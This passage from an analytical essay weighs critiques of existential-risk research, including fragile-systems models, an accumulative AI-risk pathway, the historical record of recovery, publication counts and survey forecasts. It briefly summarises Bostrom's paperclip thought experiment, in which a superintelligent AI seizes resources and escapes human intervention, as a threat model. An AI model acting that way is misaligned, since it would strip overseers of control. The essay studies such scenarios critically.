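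This change of question is useful, but it does not depend on the criticism of the field's values. Liu, Lauta and Maas largely accepted Bostrom's definition and still concluded that researchers had looked at too few routes to existential catastrophe. A person with no interest in post-human futures might also concentrate on direct killers because they are easier to analyse. The authors' judgement that AI risk is speculative also dates from 2021. What counts as speculative changes as a technology develops, so that judgement cannot support a lasting order of priority.

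Cremer and Kemp call the line between existential and merely catastrophic risks "hazy and arbitrary". They point out that nobody knows whether a single global catastrophe can permanently change humanity's course, and that economists struggle to forecast national income even a year ahead. This uncertainty is a good reason to analyse lesser shocks before excluding them. But it is not evidence that they matter, since it also applies to any claim by critics that pandemics and financial crises change the distant future.

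To show how dominant the techno-utopian approach had become, they compared citations. In May 2021, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, and *Governing Boring Apocalypses* had 24. They admitted that the comparison was imperfect. The two older papers had been in print for a combined 27 years or so, and the newer one for three. Per year in print, Bostrom's papers were cited about five times as often.

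Cremer and Kemp also criticized the earlier paper's framework, saying that it had rarely been applied and did not consider response risks, meaning the harm that countermeasures may do. The second criticism is only partly fair. Liu, Lauta and Maas left response risks out of their formula, but they did warn about them when they discussed surveillance and easy technical remedies.

The two sides have since moved closer together. Kemp was one of twelve researchers who wrote a later review, *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025). Another was Anders Sandberg, who also co-wrote the three-stage account of extinction in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*. The review concedes that early work in the field often treated risk as "essentially synonymous with hazard". It avoids the term "existential risk" because people cannot apply it without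 deciding how bad other outcomes are compared with extinction. But it also suggests the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, as a rough marker for a global catastrophe. By that measure, a pandemic that killed 20 million people would matter mainly for what it might lead to.

### Fragile systems

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim (2020) argues that technological progress can itself create vulnerabilities. He was responding to Bostrom's argument, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have so far drawn white balls (beneficial inventions) and grey balls (mixed ones), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim suggested that white and grey balls could be dangerous enough without a black one, because society becomes more fragile as technologies come to depend on each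 other. If development continues indefinitely, he expects that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse will become almost certain.

He begins with a very simple model. Suppose that a system needs all of its N components, and that each component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ. The probability that the system fails is then

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

If each component has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a system with 10 components has a 9.6 per cent chance of failing, and a system with 100 has a 63 per cent chance. If each of the 100 components has a spare that fails independently, the chance drops to about 1 per cent. But a spare that depends on the same factory or software as the original gives much less protection.

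Manheim illustrates this with farming. An efficient farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. If one of these failed, the family could often borrow from neighbours, who were rarely in trouble at the same time. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and software on distant servers. If the servers fail, every farm that uses them has the same problem at once, and workers may no longer know how to farm without them. Manheim considers this risk "likely not yet critical".

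Companies have too little incentive to prevent such failures. A company that goes bankrupt loses only what it owns, even if its collapse does far more damage to others, so it spends less on reliability than would be best for society. Moderate spending could even do harm. If it makes failures rare without eliminating them, engineers will keep adding complexity, and the eventual failure will affect a larger and more tightly connected system.

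Manheim says that fragile systems can bring down a civilisation only if people have no simpler technology to fall back on, failures are rare enough for systems to grow far beyond what anyone can maintain or replace, and one failure either triggers others or shares a cause with them. He has some evidence for the last condition. After the Japanese tsunami of 2011, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. Later research on firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers relied on the same second-tier suppliers. Such cases show that hidden dependence is common. But the pigment shortage did not destroy the car industry, and there is much less evidence that a chain of failures could spread through a whole civilisation.

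Manheim notes that computer networks seem to be a counterexample, since they are highly complex but not very fragile, because their designers built them to tolerate faults. He answers that engineers prepare for the faults they expect and keep only as many backups as the plan requires, so an unexpected fault can still be disastrous. Ecosystems are different, because many species can do the same job in different ways. This answer is reasonable, but it also implies that society can make itself more resilient. Manheim recommends investing in technologies that promote resilience.

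Manheim's forecast of near certainty is less informative than it appears, because it concerns development that continues indefinitely. Even a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of collapse each year would make collapse almost certain within 100,000 years. Present priorities depend on how fast fragility is growing, and Manheim gives no rate.

### The accumulative pathway

Toby Ord, a leading writer on existential risk, has defined an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this leaves out an accumulative pathway, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can no longer absorb another one. She applies the idea to AI, but it could also apply to a series of pandemics, wars and recessions.

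Her example of the decisive pathway is Bostrom's well-known thought experiment about a superintelligent machine whose only aim is to make paperclips. The machine first takes control of computing resources, then spreads through economic networks and infrastructure, because more resources let it make more paperclips. Each gain increases its capabilities and makes it harder for people to intervene. Nothing limits the machine in the way that starvation limits predators that eat too much of their prey.

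On the accumulative pathway, several AI systems cause trouble that at first affects only some parts of society. One may spread false news while another puts people out of work. These effects then begin to reinforce each other. A government might respond to unrest with more surveillance, for instance, which provokes more resistance and then still more surveillance, until people lose confidence in democratic institutions. Society gradually becomes less able to correct its problems, and eventually a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

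| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the trouble | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, none of them an existential threat alone |
| How it spreads | Quickly, through almost every sector | Through particular sectors, which then affect others |
| Why society cannot correct it | The system gains power and nothing limits it | Repeated disruptions have worn down society's ability to recover |
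| Final step | The system's own actions | A shock that a healthier society could have absorbed |

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fake images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of global wealth, and the world economy has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.

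In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts disrupt essential services, and already unstable financial markets collapse. Riots break out, and years of disinformation have left people too divided and distrustful to restore order. Faulty AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments struggling with their own crises cannot organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely difficult and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

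Kasirzadeh's scenario is a story, and she does not calculate the probability of any step in it. She takes its stages from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. In this approach, an initial disturbance spreads through a network, grows as it spreads, and may push the whole system past a threshold into a different state. Researchers have modelled or observed parts of this sequence in electricity grids, financial markets and the climate, but Kasirzadeh relies on narrative to link those cases to the end of civilisation. Her graph of the two pathways has no units on its time axis, and she leaves the location of the thresholds to later work. She also calls for simulations and for new methods of estimating how small risks combine.

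Two parts of the story are weaker than the rest. In her general account, a "modest perturbation" can bring down a weakened society, but the trigger in the story is a simultaneous attack on three continents, which would be a catastrophe in any society. The story therefore does little to show that a small shock could have the same result. It also ends abruptly, with wars and global disorder but no explanation of why the survivors would never rebuild. The collapse is existential only if they never do.

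Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without causing extinction or a collapse beyond recovery. She replies that they were far less connected than the modern world, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. That shows how widely a shock can now spread, but not that its effects would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions, so the theory would be of little use. She replies that the world is complex, and that the theory shows regulators what they need to monitor. This explains why monitoring would be valuable, but she cannot yet say at what level the measurements should cause alarm.

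She claims only that there is "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. A detailed story is a poor guide to how likely either is. If each of five steps had a 50 per cent chance of following from the one before, all five would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, but there could be thousands of other routes to the same end. The scenario shows what an accumulative catastrophe might look like, but readers cannot use it to estimate the probability of one.

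### The record of recovery

Humanity has recovered from every great shock in recorded history. Europe's population recovered from the Black Death, though it took well over a century. World population kept growing after the 1918 influenza. By 1960, West Germany and Japan were richer than they had been before the Second World War. This record counts against any claim that such shocks usually lead to permanent collapse.

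Humanity's record of recovery is weaker evidence against the claim that such a shock occasionally does permanent damage. Suppose that six of the disasters on Bostrom and Cirkovic's list, from the Black Death to the Second World War, each had an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so. Humanity would still have had a 53 per cent chance of recovering from all six, or 26 per cent if the chance of permanent damage was 20 per cent each time. The chance of recovering from all six falls to 1 in 20 only if each disaster had about a 39 per cent chance of doing permanent damage. The record therefore makes a very high figure implausible, but it cannot be used to distinguish 1 per cent from 10 per cent. In the invented example, the shock mattered at 0.2 per cent.

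A longer record of survival can support a tighter upper bound on the risk of extinction. Cremer and Kemp cite a bound of 1 in 14,000 per year for natural hazards. If the yearly risk were that high, a species would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, roughly the age of *Homo sapiens*. Since humans are still here, the yearly risk from nature was probably much lower. But Cremer and Kemp point out that such estimates assume people today are exactly as vulnerable as people were in the Palaeolithic. The estimates also cover only natural hazards, not nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens.

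A more basic problem with inferring safety from survival is that survivors will never find an extinction in their own past, however likely one was. If 100 planets each faced a disaster with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, about ten would survive. The inhabitants of all ten could truthfully say that they had never suffered an extinction, but they would be wrong to conclude that they had been safe. Disasters that kill a large part of the population but not all of it are better evidence, because they leave survivors to observe them. Such disasters seem to have been rare in recorded history, which is mildly reassuring. A collapse that left people alive but permanently without industry would also leave witnesses, so the problem is less serious there than for extinction.

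The critics' best reply is that the world has changed since those recoveries. After 1945, Western Europe rebuilt with help from the United States, whose factories the war had left intact. If a future shock damaged every rich country at once, there might be nobody able to help. But connections between countries also carry food, medicine, money and knowledge to the places that need them. Arnscheidt and colleagues distinguish destabilising feedbacks, which amplify a change, from stabilising ones, which dampen it. They note that most systems of interest contain several feedbacks, which can change in strength. Greater connection probably strengthens some feedbacks of each kind, and the theory alone does not show which kind will dominate.

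History offers some support for the idea that disruptions accumulate. Liu, Lauta and Maas point to studies of past civilisations that declined slowly from several interacting causes, where even small outside shocks could destabilise an already weak society. According to Arnscheidt and colleagues, researchers have interpreted the collapse of Bronze Age societies in a similar way. Those collapses were regional, and the survivors' descendants or people elsewhere eventually built complex societies again. They are evidence that small shocks can combine to destroy a civilisation, but not that they can permanently end civilisation everywhere.

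The cluster of crises that Rust traced to the First World War may be the closest modern parallel. Civilisation did not collapse, but the Second World War drove the United States to build the atomic bomb, and Bostrom himself counted the bomb's first test as an existential risk. Physicists might well have developed nuclear weapons later in peacetime, so it is hard to say how much risk the war added in the long run. Still, a conventional war of a kind that Bostrom classed as endurable led to a new hazard that could threaten everyone. This route is easier to document than a gradual loss of resilience, but it gets little attention in either the fragile world hypothesis or the accumulative pathway.

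Great shocks can also reduce some vulnerabilities. The historian Walter Scheidel argues that wealth inequality within a country rises until a pandemic, revolution, mass war or state collapse reduces it, and Cremer and Kemp find his case compelling. If inequality makes a society more fragile, some of the worst disasters in history left their survivors better protected in that respect. Critics who count the ways a shock weakens society should also account for effects like this one.

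### Priorities and tests

Even if lesser shocks do add to existential risk, a government or a research institute cannot work on every vulnerability. Liu, Lauta and Maas suggest concentrating limited resources where action is feasible. In their partial ranking, law and policy can do almost nothing about ontological vulnerabilities and progressively more about passive, active and intentional ones. This ranks vulnerabilities by how easily people can influence them, not by how much risk each one adds. A government that had to choose between supporting a wider range of crops and ending launch-on-warning would need to know both. Manheim acknowledges that he does not know which failures are most important, likely or tractable.

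Cremer and Kemp prefer to ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, which is the missing quantity. But they distrust subjective estimates of existential risk, including Ord's figure of 1 in 6 for the coming century, because nobody can easily check them. An estimate of how much a recession adds to the chance of extinction would be even harder to check. Critics have to either find some other way to choose or accept such numbers and hold their own claims to the standards they apply to the field's.

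People can sometimes set priorities without precise probabilities. A secure source of food that does not need sunlight would help in a volcanic winter, or after an asteroid impact or nuclear war that darkened the sky. If it cost the same as a measure that helped equally after an eruption but did nothing in the other two cases, it would be the better choice however likely each disaster was. Looking for vulnerabilities that several hazards share is probably the most practical use of the longer list. This method does not help people choose between unrelated measures, such as banking reform and missile policy.

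A different problem with the broad claim that everything interacts is that no observation could refute it. A proponent can attribute a shock that spreads to destabilising feedbacks and one that fades to stabilising feedbacks. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that in complex systems large changes can have small effects and small changes large ones. They say their framework is a way to connect concepts and structure research, not a complete causal model. To predict a collapse with it, a researcher would have to specify which systems would fail, after how much stress, and by when.

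Manheim does better than most because he states what would prove him wrong. His hypothesis would fail if new technology came to favour robustness over efficiency in every critical system, such as farming, communications and transport. It would also fail if resources became so abundant that resilience was easy to provide, or if engineers learned to foresee failures well enough to prevent them. These conditions are real but demanding. The first would not be met if even one critical system kept becoming more fragile.

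The accumulative pathway also has testable consequences. If successive shocks wear down resilience, societies should take longer to recover from a later shock than from an earlier one of similar size. Researchers could compare how long employment, trade and trust in government took to recover after different recessions, or how far local power failures have spread in different decades. Steadily faster recoveries would count against the theory, while slower ones would support it but show only that society was becoming more fragile, not that it would eventually collapse beyond repair. Nobody could confirm such a collapse by observation until it happened, and the same is true of a decisive catastrophe caused by a superintelligent machine.

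## What the field published

Critics also claim that the field hardly studied lesser shocks, regardless of what those shocks might lead to. This is their easiest claim to check, because publications show what researchers studied. Judging by those publications, the claim is too sweeping for pandemics, fairer for war and political breakdown, and close to the truth for financial crises.

### Counting the literature

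The most systematic count comes from Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text. Many had nothing to do with the fate of humanity, because "existential risk" can also refer to a threat to an industry or a single patient.

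Jehn and colleagues grouped the documents by the references they shared, assuming that papers citing the same works belong to the same discussion. A shared reference counted for less if many papers cited it. A work cited by only two papers in the collection added a half to the strength of the link between them, while a work cited by 200 added only a two-hundredth to each link. This prevented a famous work, such as Bostrom's 2002 paper, from tying the whole collection together.

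Roughly half of the documents had too little in common with the rest to join the main network, so the team looked through those by hand. Software divided the others into clusters. The team then read titles and abstracts and dropped the clusters that most members considered irrelevant. They kept 1,105 documents, about a third of the original results, in ten clusters. One cluster holds the field's founding texts. The others cover AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security and global resilience, risk management, reasoning about risk, and emerging biotechnology.

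Output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, although some of these mention the terms only in passing. AI is the largest subject, with around a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change is a close second. AI's true share is probably higher, because researchers post much of the technical work on AI risk to online forums that OpenAlex does not cover. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, and none of the ten clusters is mainly about finance, political breakdown or conflict.

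These figures measure only attention, so a paper that badly underrated pandemics counts as much as one that judged them correctly. Totals also vary a great deal with the search method. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, searched for the same two terms in Scopus, a commercial database, and found 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk". In Web of Science they found 244 and 76. Jehn and colleagues probably found so many more because they searched full texts where they could. Each subject's share is therefore more informative than the total.

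### Pandemics

The pandemics cluster is weaker evidence against the critics than it appears. According to Jehn and colleagues, most papers in it use "existential risk" as a general description of how dangerous pandemics are, and only some use it in Bostrom's sense. The cluster includes a history of face masks that begins with the Manchurian plague of 1910–11, and a study of how health authorities came to overestimate the H1N1 influenza pandemic. Researchers who wrote papers like these may never have thought of themselves as studying existential risk.

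In 2020 the number of new papers on pandemics rose, while the number in every other cluster fell or stayed flat. The field's total output dipped, though that of science as a whole did not. Jehn and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 drew researchers away from their usual subjects. This is plausible, but a count of papers cannot show which researchers changed subject. Papers written because of COVID-19 are also weak evidence of how much researchers in the field cared about pandemics beforehand.

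Earlier documents are a better guide. The book that Bostrom and Cirkovic edited in 2008 had 22 chapters. After an introduction and eight background chapters, on subjects such as cognitive bias and insurance, it dealt with hazards in three groups:

- From nature, it covered supervolcanoes, comets and asteroids, and radiation from events in space.
- Among unintended consequences, it covered climate change, pandemics, AI, physics experiments and social collapse.
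- Among hostile acts, it covered nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, engineered pathogens, nanotechnology and totalitarian government.

Disease therefore had two chapters, one on natural plagues and one on biotechnology and its misuse.

*Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014) explained how Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was then part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was choosing which catastrophic risks to work on. It had looked briefly at climate change, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons, antibiotic resistance, biosecurity and geomagnetic storms, and was still investigating AI. Berger's three leading contenders were, in order of preference, biosecurity, research on geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and AI, which his colleague Holden Karnofsky rated more highly than he did. Berger put biosecurity first partly because it combined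 speculative future threats with a credible present one. He thought the greatest present threat was a natural pandemic, especially of influenza.

This counts against the claim that people in the field ignored anything short of extinction, and against the defence that they could leave ordinary epidemics to health agencies. Berger knew the United States government had spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012. He still saw room for a new funder, because he knew of only one American foundation active in the area and thought private money might influence the much larger public budget. His post sets out priorities but records no grants, and he said that what to fund within biosecurity was still an open question.

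Berger thought antibiotic resistance was unlikely to threaten civilisation, since humanity had survived without antibiotics until about 1940, and he expected others to take up the problem as it grew. In this case, the argument that lesser shocks are somebody else's job actually guided a decision. Survival before 1940 is a sound argument that resistance alone would not end civilisation, but it does not settle whether a society that relied on antibiotics for surgery and dense cities would cope without them as well as one that had never had them.

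### War, finance and politics

The older documents cover other lesser shocks much less. The 2008 book has chapters on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism but none on conventional war. It also has none on financial crises, although it came out in the year of the worst one in decades and its editors had named economic collapse as an example of a global catastrophe. The chapters on totalitarian government and social collapse come closest to the critics' concern about failing institutions, but both deal with extreme cases.

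Berger's list also omits banking crises and conventional war, though his definition was broad enough to include them. He counted as catastrophic any risk that could worsen humanity's very long-term course, and his first example was "a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of global standards of living", which a severe enough depression could cause. Open Philanthropy was studying policy causes in a separate inquiry, so subjects missing from this list may have been covered elsewhere in its work. Still, both documents' definitions included disasters well short of extinction, so critics who blame the omissions on a preoccupation with extinction need to show that it shaped people's choices even after they had adopted broader definitions.

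Later surveys of the field found similar gaps. Florian Jehn's guide to lists of catastrophes, *What could go wrong?*, describes a 2023 review by Sepasspour of 31 books and 7 reports on global catastrophic risk. The hazards that came up most often were AI, biotechnology, climate change, ecological collapse, asteroids and comets, nuclear weapons, pandemics and supervolcanic eruptions. None of these eight is economic or political, unless nuclear weapons count. Tähtinen and colleagues (2024) tried to list every crisis a society might face and arrived at 153, of which 34 were political and 23 economic. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the longer list includes problems like corruption and unreliable broadband that nobody would expect to kill millions, but political and economic crises make up more than a third of it.

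Jehn and colleagues found no document that explicitly examined conflict between great powers as a global catastrophic risk. They called the lack of attention to nuclear war "especially striking", given how old and how immediate the threat is. They did find some work on it, including a paper that concluded 100 nuclear weapons are enough for deterrence. In the food security cluster, researchers mostly mention nuclear war as a reason to study how people might eat if soot blocked the sun. The field has therefore published papers on nuclear war, but they did not form a distinct cluster.

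Jehn and colleagues offer an innocent explanation. Scholars have studied nuclear war since 1945, more than half a century before the field began, and they have their own literature and don't need the field's vocabulary. Concern about AI became widespread at about the same time as the term "existential risk", so the two developed together. Jehn and colleagues suspect something similar explains why they found ecological collapse surprisingly neglected. Boyd and Wilson (2020) searched the United Nations' digital library and found that 69 per cent of explicit mentions of existential threats concerned nuclear war, while AI barely appeared. This supports the idea that others were already dealing with nuclear war. Researchers in a small field who wanted to add something new had reason to concentrate on AI.

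But a gap in the publications could mean either that researchers deliberately left a subject to others or that they never thought about it. Citations could help distinguish the two, because researchers who rely on work in neighbouring fields should cite it. Jehn and colleagues report that most research on nuclear war has no bibliographic connection to the field, which suggests that the two exchanged few ideas. This is only weak evidence of neglect, because the search covered documents that use the field's own terms. It would miss work on escalation by an analyst who knew the nuclear literature thoroughly but didn't use those terms.

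The same limitation affects every subject. Florian Jehn's review missed his own study of seaweed as a food source after a nuclear war because the study uses neither search term. Research on several major farming regions failing at once can also be hard to find this way. Such a search would find little of the biosecurity work Berger funded if the people he funded published as epidemiologists. The count therefore probably understates practical work on lesser shocks and overstates the share of general discussion about the fate of humanity.

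The documents outside the main network include work by several of the field's critics, among them Cremer and Kemp, Schuster and Woods, and Kasirzadeh, as well as Andrew Leigh's book on populism as a danger to the long term. Jehn and colleagues say that most such documents share few references with the rest or lack reference lists in the catalogue. So work on political breakdown existed, but it was scattered, and some of it was on the margins of the literature that researchers in the field cited.

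Open Philanthropy paid for the review, and Kemp is one of its co-authors. Jehn works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, whose members wrote much of the food security cluster. These researchers have an interest in concluding that the field should do more on subjects other than AI. But the main gaps do not depend on their judgement, because they published their data and code, and anyone can rerun the search.

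### From single hazards to cascades

Since about 2018, more researchers have asked how one failure leads to another. Sundaram and Mani, who work at the Cambridge centre, follow Beard and Torres in dividing the field's history into three overlapping waves. In the first, scientists alarmed by their own discoveries traced simple chains of events, such as nuclear war causing fires, then soot in the upper atmosphere, then famine. In the second, philosophers led by Bostrom concentrated on how much humanity stood to lose. In the most recent, people from many disciplines study vulnerabilities and how harm spreads through connected systems.

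Research on volcanoes illustrates the change. The 2008 book had a chapter on super-eruptions, which could cool the whole planet. In a 2021 paper that Sundaram and Mani describe, Mani and colleagues looked instead at places where shipping lanes, submarine cables and other critical systems run close to active volcanoes. They argued that a much smaller eruption at one of these "pinch points" could have global effects. Such an eruption is a lesser shock in the critics' sense, and members of the field studied it because of what it might trigger.

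The same approach reached the United Nations in 2023, in a report for its disaster-risk office. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, started from an official list of 302 hazards and asked which of them could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe if societies were sufficiently vulnerable and exposed. They sent a survey to specialists in each type of hazard and used 254 of the responses, along with a literature review and two rounds of consultation with experts. Ten hazards qualified:

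| Type | Hazards that could escalate |
|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic gases and aerosols |
| Biological | Deadly pandemics; antimicrobial resistance; harmful algal blooms |
| Technological | Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter; radiation; infrastructure disruption; hazards from internet-connected devices |
| Social | International armed conflict; environmental damage from conflict |

They added climate change and AI separately, as processes that could create or amplify other hazards.

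This list includes antibiotic resistance, which Berger had set aside, and armed conflict, whether or not it is nuclear, but not financial crises. Most of the respondents came from groups linked to the UN's disaster office and had no obvious attachment to Bostrom's ideas, so the list is evidence that finance is left out for reasons other than a preoccupation with extinction. That evidence is modest, because the survey asked about catastrophes on the field's scale. The method was also closer to the older work than the report's theme suggests. Stauffer and colleagues observed that the field's literature "primarily focuses on hazards", but they also started from a list of hazards, in order to connect that literature with research on systemic risk. They treat failing institutions mainly as an effect, since the erosion of trust and cooperation is one of ten characteristics that they think escalating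 hazards share.

Stauffer and colleagues also give the field's defenders some support. In their view, governments prepare for events of known frequency and manageable severity, and are not equipped for the worst cases. If so, specialists in the worst cases were doing work that governments were not. But Stauffer and colleagues also recommend studying disasters such as Ebola and COVID-19 to learn how harm escalates, so on their account the specialists need to study lesser disasters to do that work well.

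Political breakdown is much more prominent in a horizon scan by Dal Prá and colleagues (2024), an exercise in which experts try to spot neglected problems early. Florian Jehn, one of the participants, writes in *What could go wrong?* that 32 scientists proposed 96 issues they thought were escaping notice and narrowed them down to 15. One of these was a decline in the capacity of states to govern, caused by rising debt, falling trust and political instability. Others were political radicalisation as the environment deteriorates, the loss of a few hubs on which world trade depends, and failures that spread through the food system. The selection supports the critics because it shows that these scientists believed weak institutions could contribute to a global catastrophe and that the field had paid them too little attention.

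| | Pandemics | War | Financial crisis | Political breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic's book (2008) | Natural and engineered | Nuclear only | No chapter | Totalitarianism; social collapse |
| Berger's list (2014) | First choice | Nuclear only, judged more crowded | Absent | Absent |
| Stauffer and colleagues (2023) | Among the ten | Armed conflict in general | Absent | As an effect of other hazards |
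| Horizon scan (2024) | AI-assisted biological weapons | Autonomous weapons; AI in nuclear forces | Only as government debt | Several issues |

These recent documents are less independent than they look. Sundaram and Mani helped to write the UN report and prepared their own review as background for it, though the review was published two years after the report. Sundaram also co-wrote both Jehn's review and the 2025 review by Arnscheidt and colleagues. The apparent change of direction could therefore be due in large part to one circle of researchers, many of them in Cambridge. Sundaram and Mani's survey of institutes suggests that the change is still limited. The most common subjects are still AI, biological risk, natural hazards, nuclear risk, climate and biodiversity, and global justice, while dedicated programmes on cascades and networks of risk are less common.

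While researchers took more interest in lesser shocks as causes, many of them raised the threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. Stauffer and colleagues, and later Sundaram and Mani, set it at the loss of a tenth of humanity, as Arnscheidt and colleagues do, but admit that the figure is arbitrary. Another group, which included Kemp, has proposed a quarter. Sundaram and Mani point out that neither COVID-19 nor even the 1918 influenza reached 10 per cent, although both would have met the 2008 threshold.

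## What the field forecast

Researchers may write little about a danger and still judge its probability well. To test the foresight claim, critics need estimates recorded before the outcome was known. Two sets are especially useful, one from a 2008 conference in Oxford and one from a 2022 forecasting tournament. They give the claim little support in the case of pandemics and war, and they are barely relevant to financial crises or political upheaval.

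### The 2008 survey

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford answered an informal survey. They gave their best guess at the chance of eight kinds of disaster before 2100, at up to three levels of severity. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, published the median answers. These are the five that matter most here:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
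|---|---|---|---|
| Deadliest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Deadliest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The other three were nanotechnology weapons, nanotechnology accidents and nuclear terrorism. For extinction from any cause, the median was 19 per cent.

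These respondents thought lesser disasters were plausible, and more likely than extinction. They rated a natural pandemic that killed a million people as more likely than not, and as 1,200 times likelier than one that killed everyone. The ratio was 30 for nuclear war and 15 for an engineered pandemic, but only 2 for AI. Beckstead later described the same pattern, also with a possible exception for AI.

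The survey's median estimates were 60 per cent for a pandemic with a million deaths and 0.05 per cent for one that causes extinction. Dividing the second by the first gives 1 in 1,200, but this may not be the chance that respondents gave such a pandemic of going on to kill everyone. The calculation would be correct for a single respondent, because any pandemic that kills everyone also kills a million, but the two medians may come from different people. Suppose that three people had answered. The first gave 90 per cent for a million deaths and 0.05 per cent for extinction, the second gave 60 and 0.01 per cent, and the third gave 30 and 1 per cent. The medians would be the same as in the survey, yet the chance of extinction, given a million deaths, would be 1 in 1,800 for the first person, 1 in 6,000 for the second and 1 in 30 for the third.

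Even one respondent's ratio would leave out the effect that interests critics most, one disaster helping to cause another. Respondents estimated only how many people the pandemic itself would kill. If a pandemic weakened governments and a nuclear war followed, the survey would count the war's deaths separately. It therefore gives no estimate comparable to the 0.2 percentage points in the invented example.

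The median forecast of 60 per cent may have been too low. Influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly a million people or more. If pandemics like these kept arriving three times a century, the chance of at least one between 2008 and 2100 would be about 94 per cent. Respondents may have expected better medicine to reduce the danger. Spread evenly over the period, a 60 per cent chance is just under 1 per cent a year, or about 11 per cent by 2020. COVID-19, which killed millions, met the threshold within twelve years, assuming it had a natural origin. One pandemic is too little evidence to decide between 60 and 94 per cent, but respondents who gave better than even odds had not dismissed the possibility.

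The 98 per cent forecast for war is a less impressive success. Wars since 2008, including those in Syria, Ethiopia and Ukraine, have together killed more than a million people. But the question covered all wars over 92 years, so almost anyone would have given a high figure. The answers do not show whether respondents expected a large conventional war between states.

Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take the results with "a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant a probability of zero, so the true medians could be lower. They also suspected bias, because people tend to give a higher total when a question divides a danger into several parts, and to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. They plotted the individual answers but did not state how many people responded. People who attend a conference on catastrophe are also probably more worried about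 it than most.

The survey measured severity only in deaths, which is a more serious limitation for this dispute. It took place two months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, but it had no row for a financial crisis or for democratic decline. Respondents could add their own risks, and several wrote in a totalitarian world government or shortages of resources. Others suggested bad crisis management, attacks on societies that depend on fragile computer systems, and declining standards of quality assurance. Sandberg and Bostrom mention no one who added a financial crisis.

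Some respondents also advised policymakers to build up society's resilience and to prepare for categories of disaster rather than individual types. So at least a few people at the conference were already thinking about vulnerability years before Liu, Lauta and Maas complained that the field had concentrated on hazards. But the survey has no record of how likely respondents thought the institutional failures they named were.

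### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, was much more careful. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The rest were experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general.

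The Forecasting Research Institute has published two versions of how the group was divided. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which introduces a series of posts, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because 80 superforecasters would be too few. She reports that 89 completed the opening survey, and the institute counts 88 who answered the question on nuclear catastrophe.

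Superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, who debated the questions again before submitting final forecasts. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the task.

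The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of at least 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of that period, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. The totals for all causes in the table below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In the other rows, the experts are specialists in nuclear weapons or biological risk.

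| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
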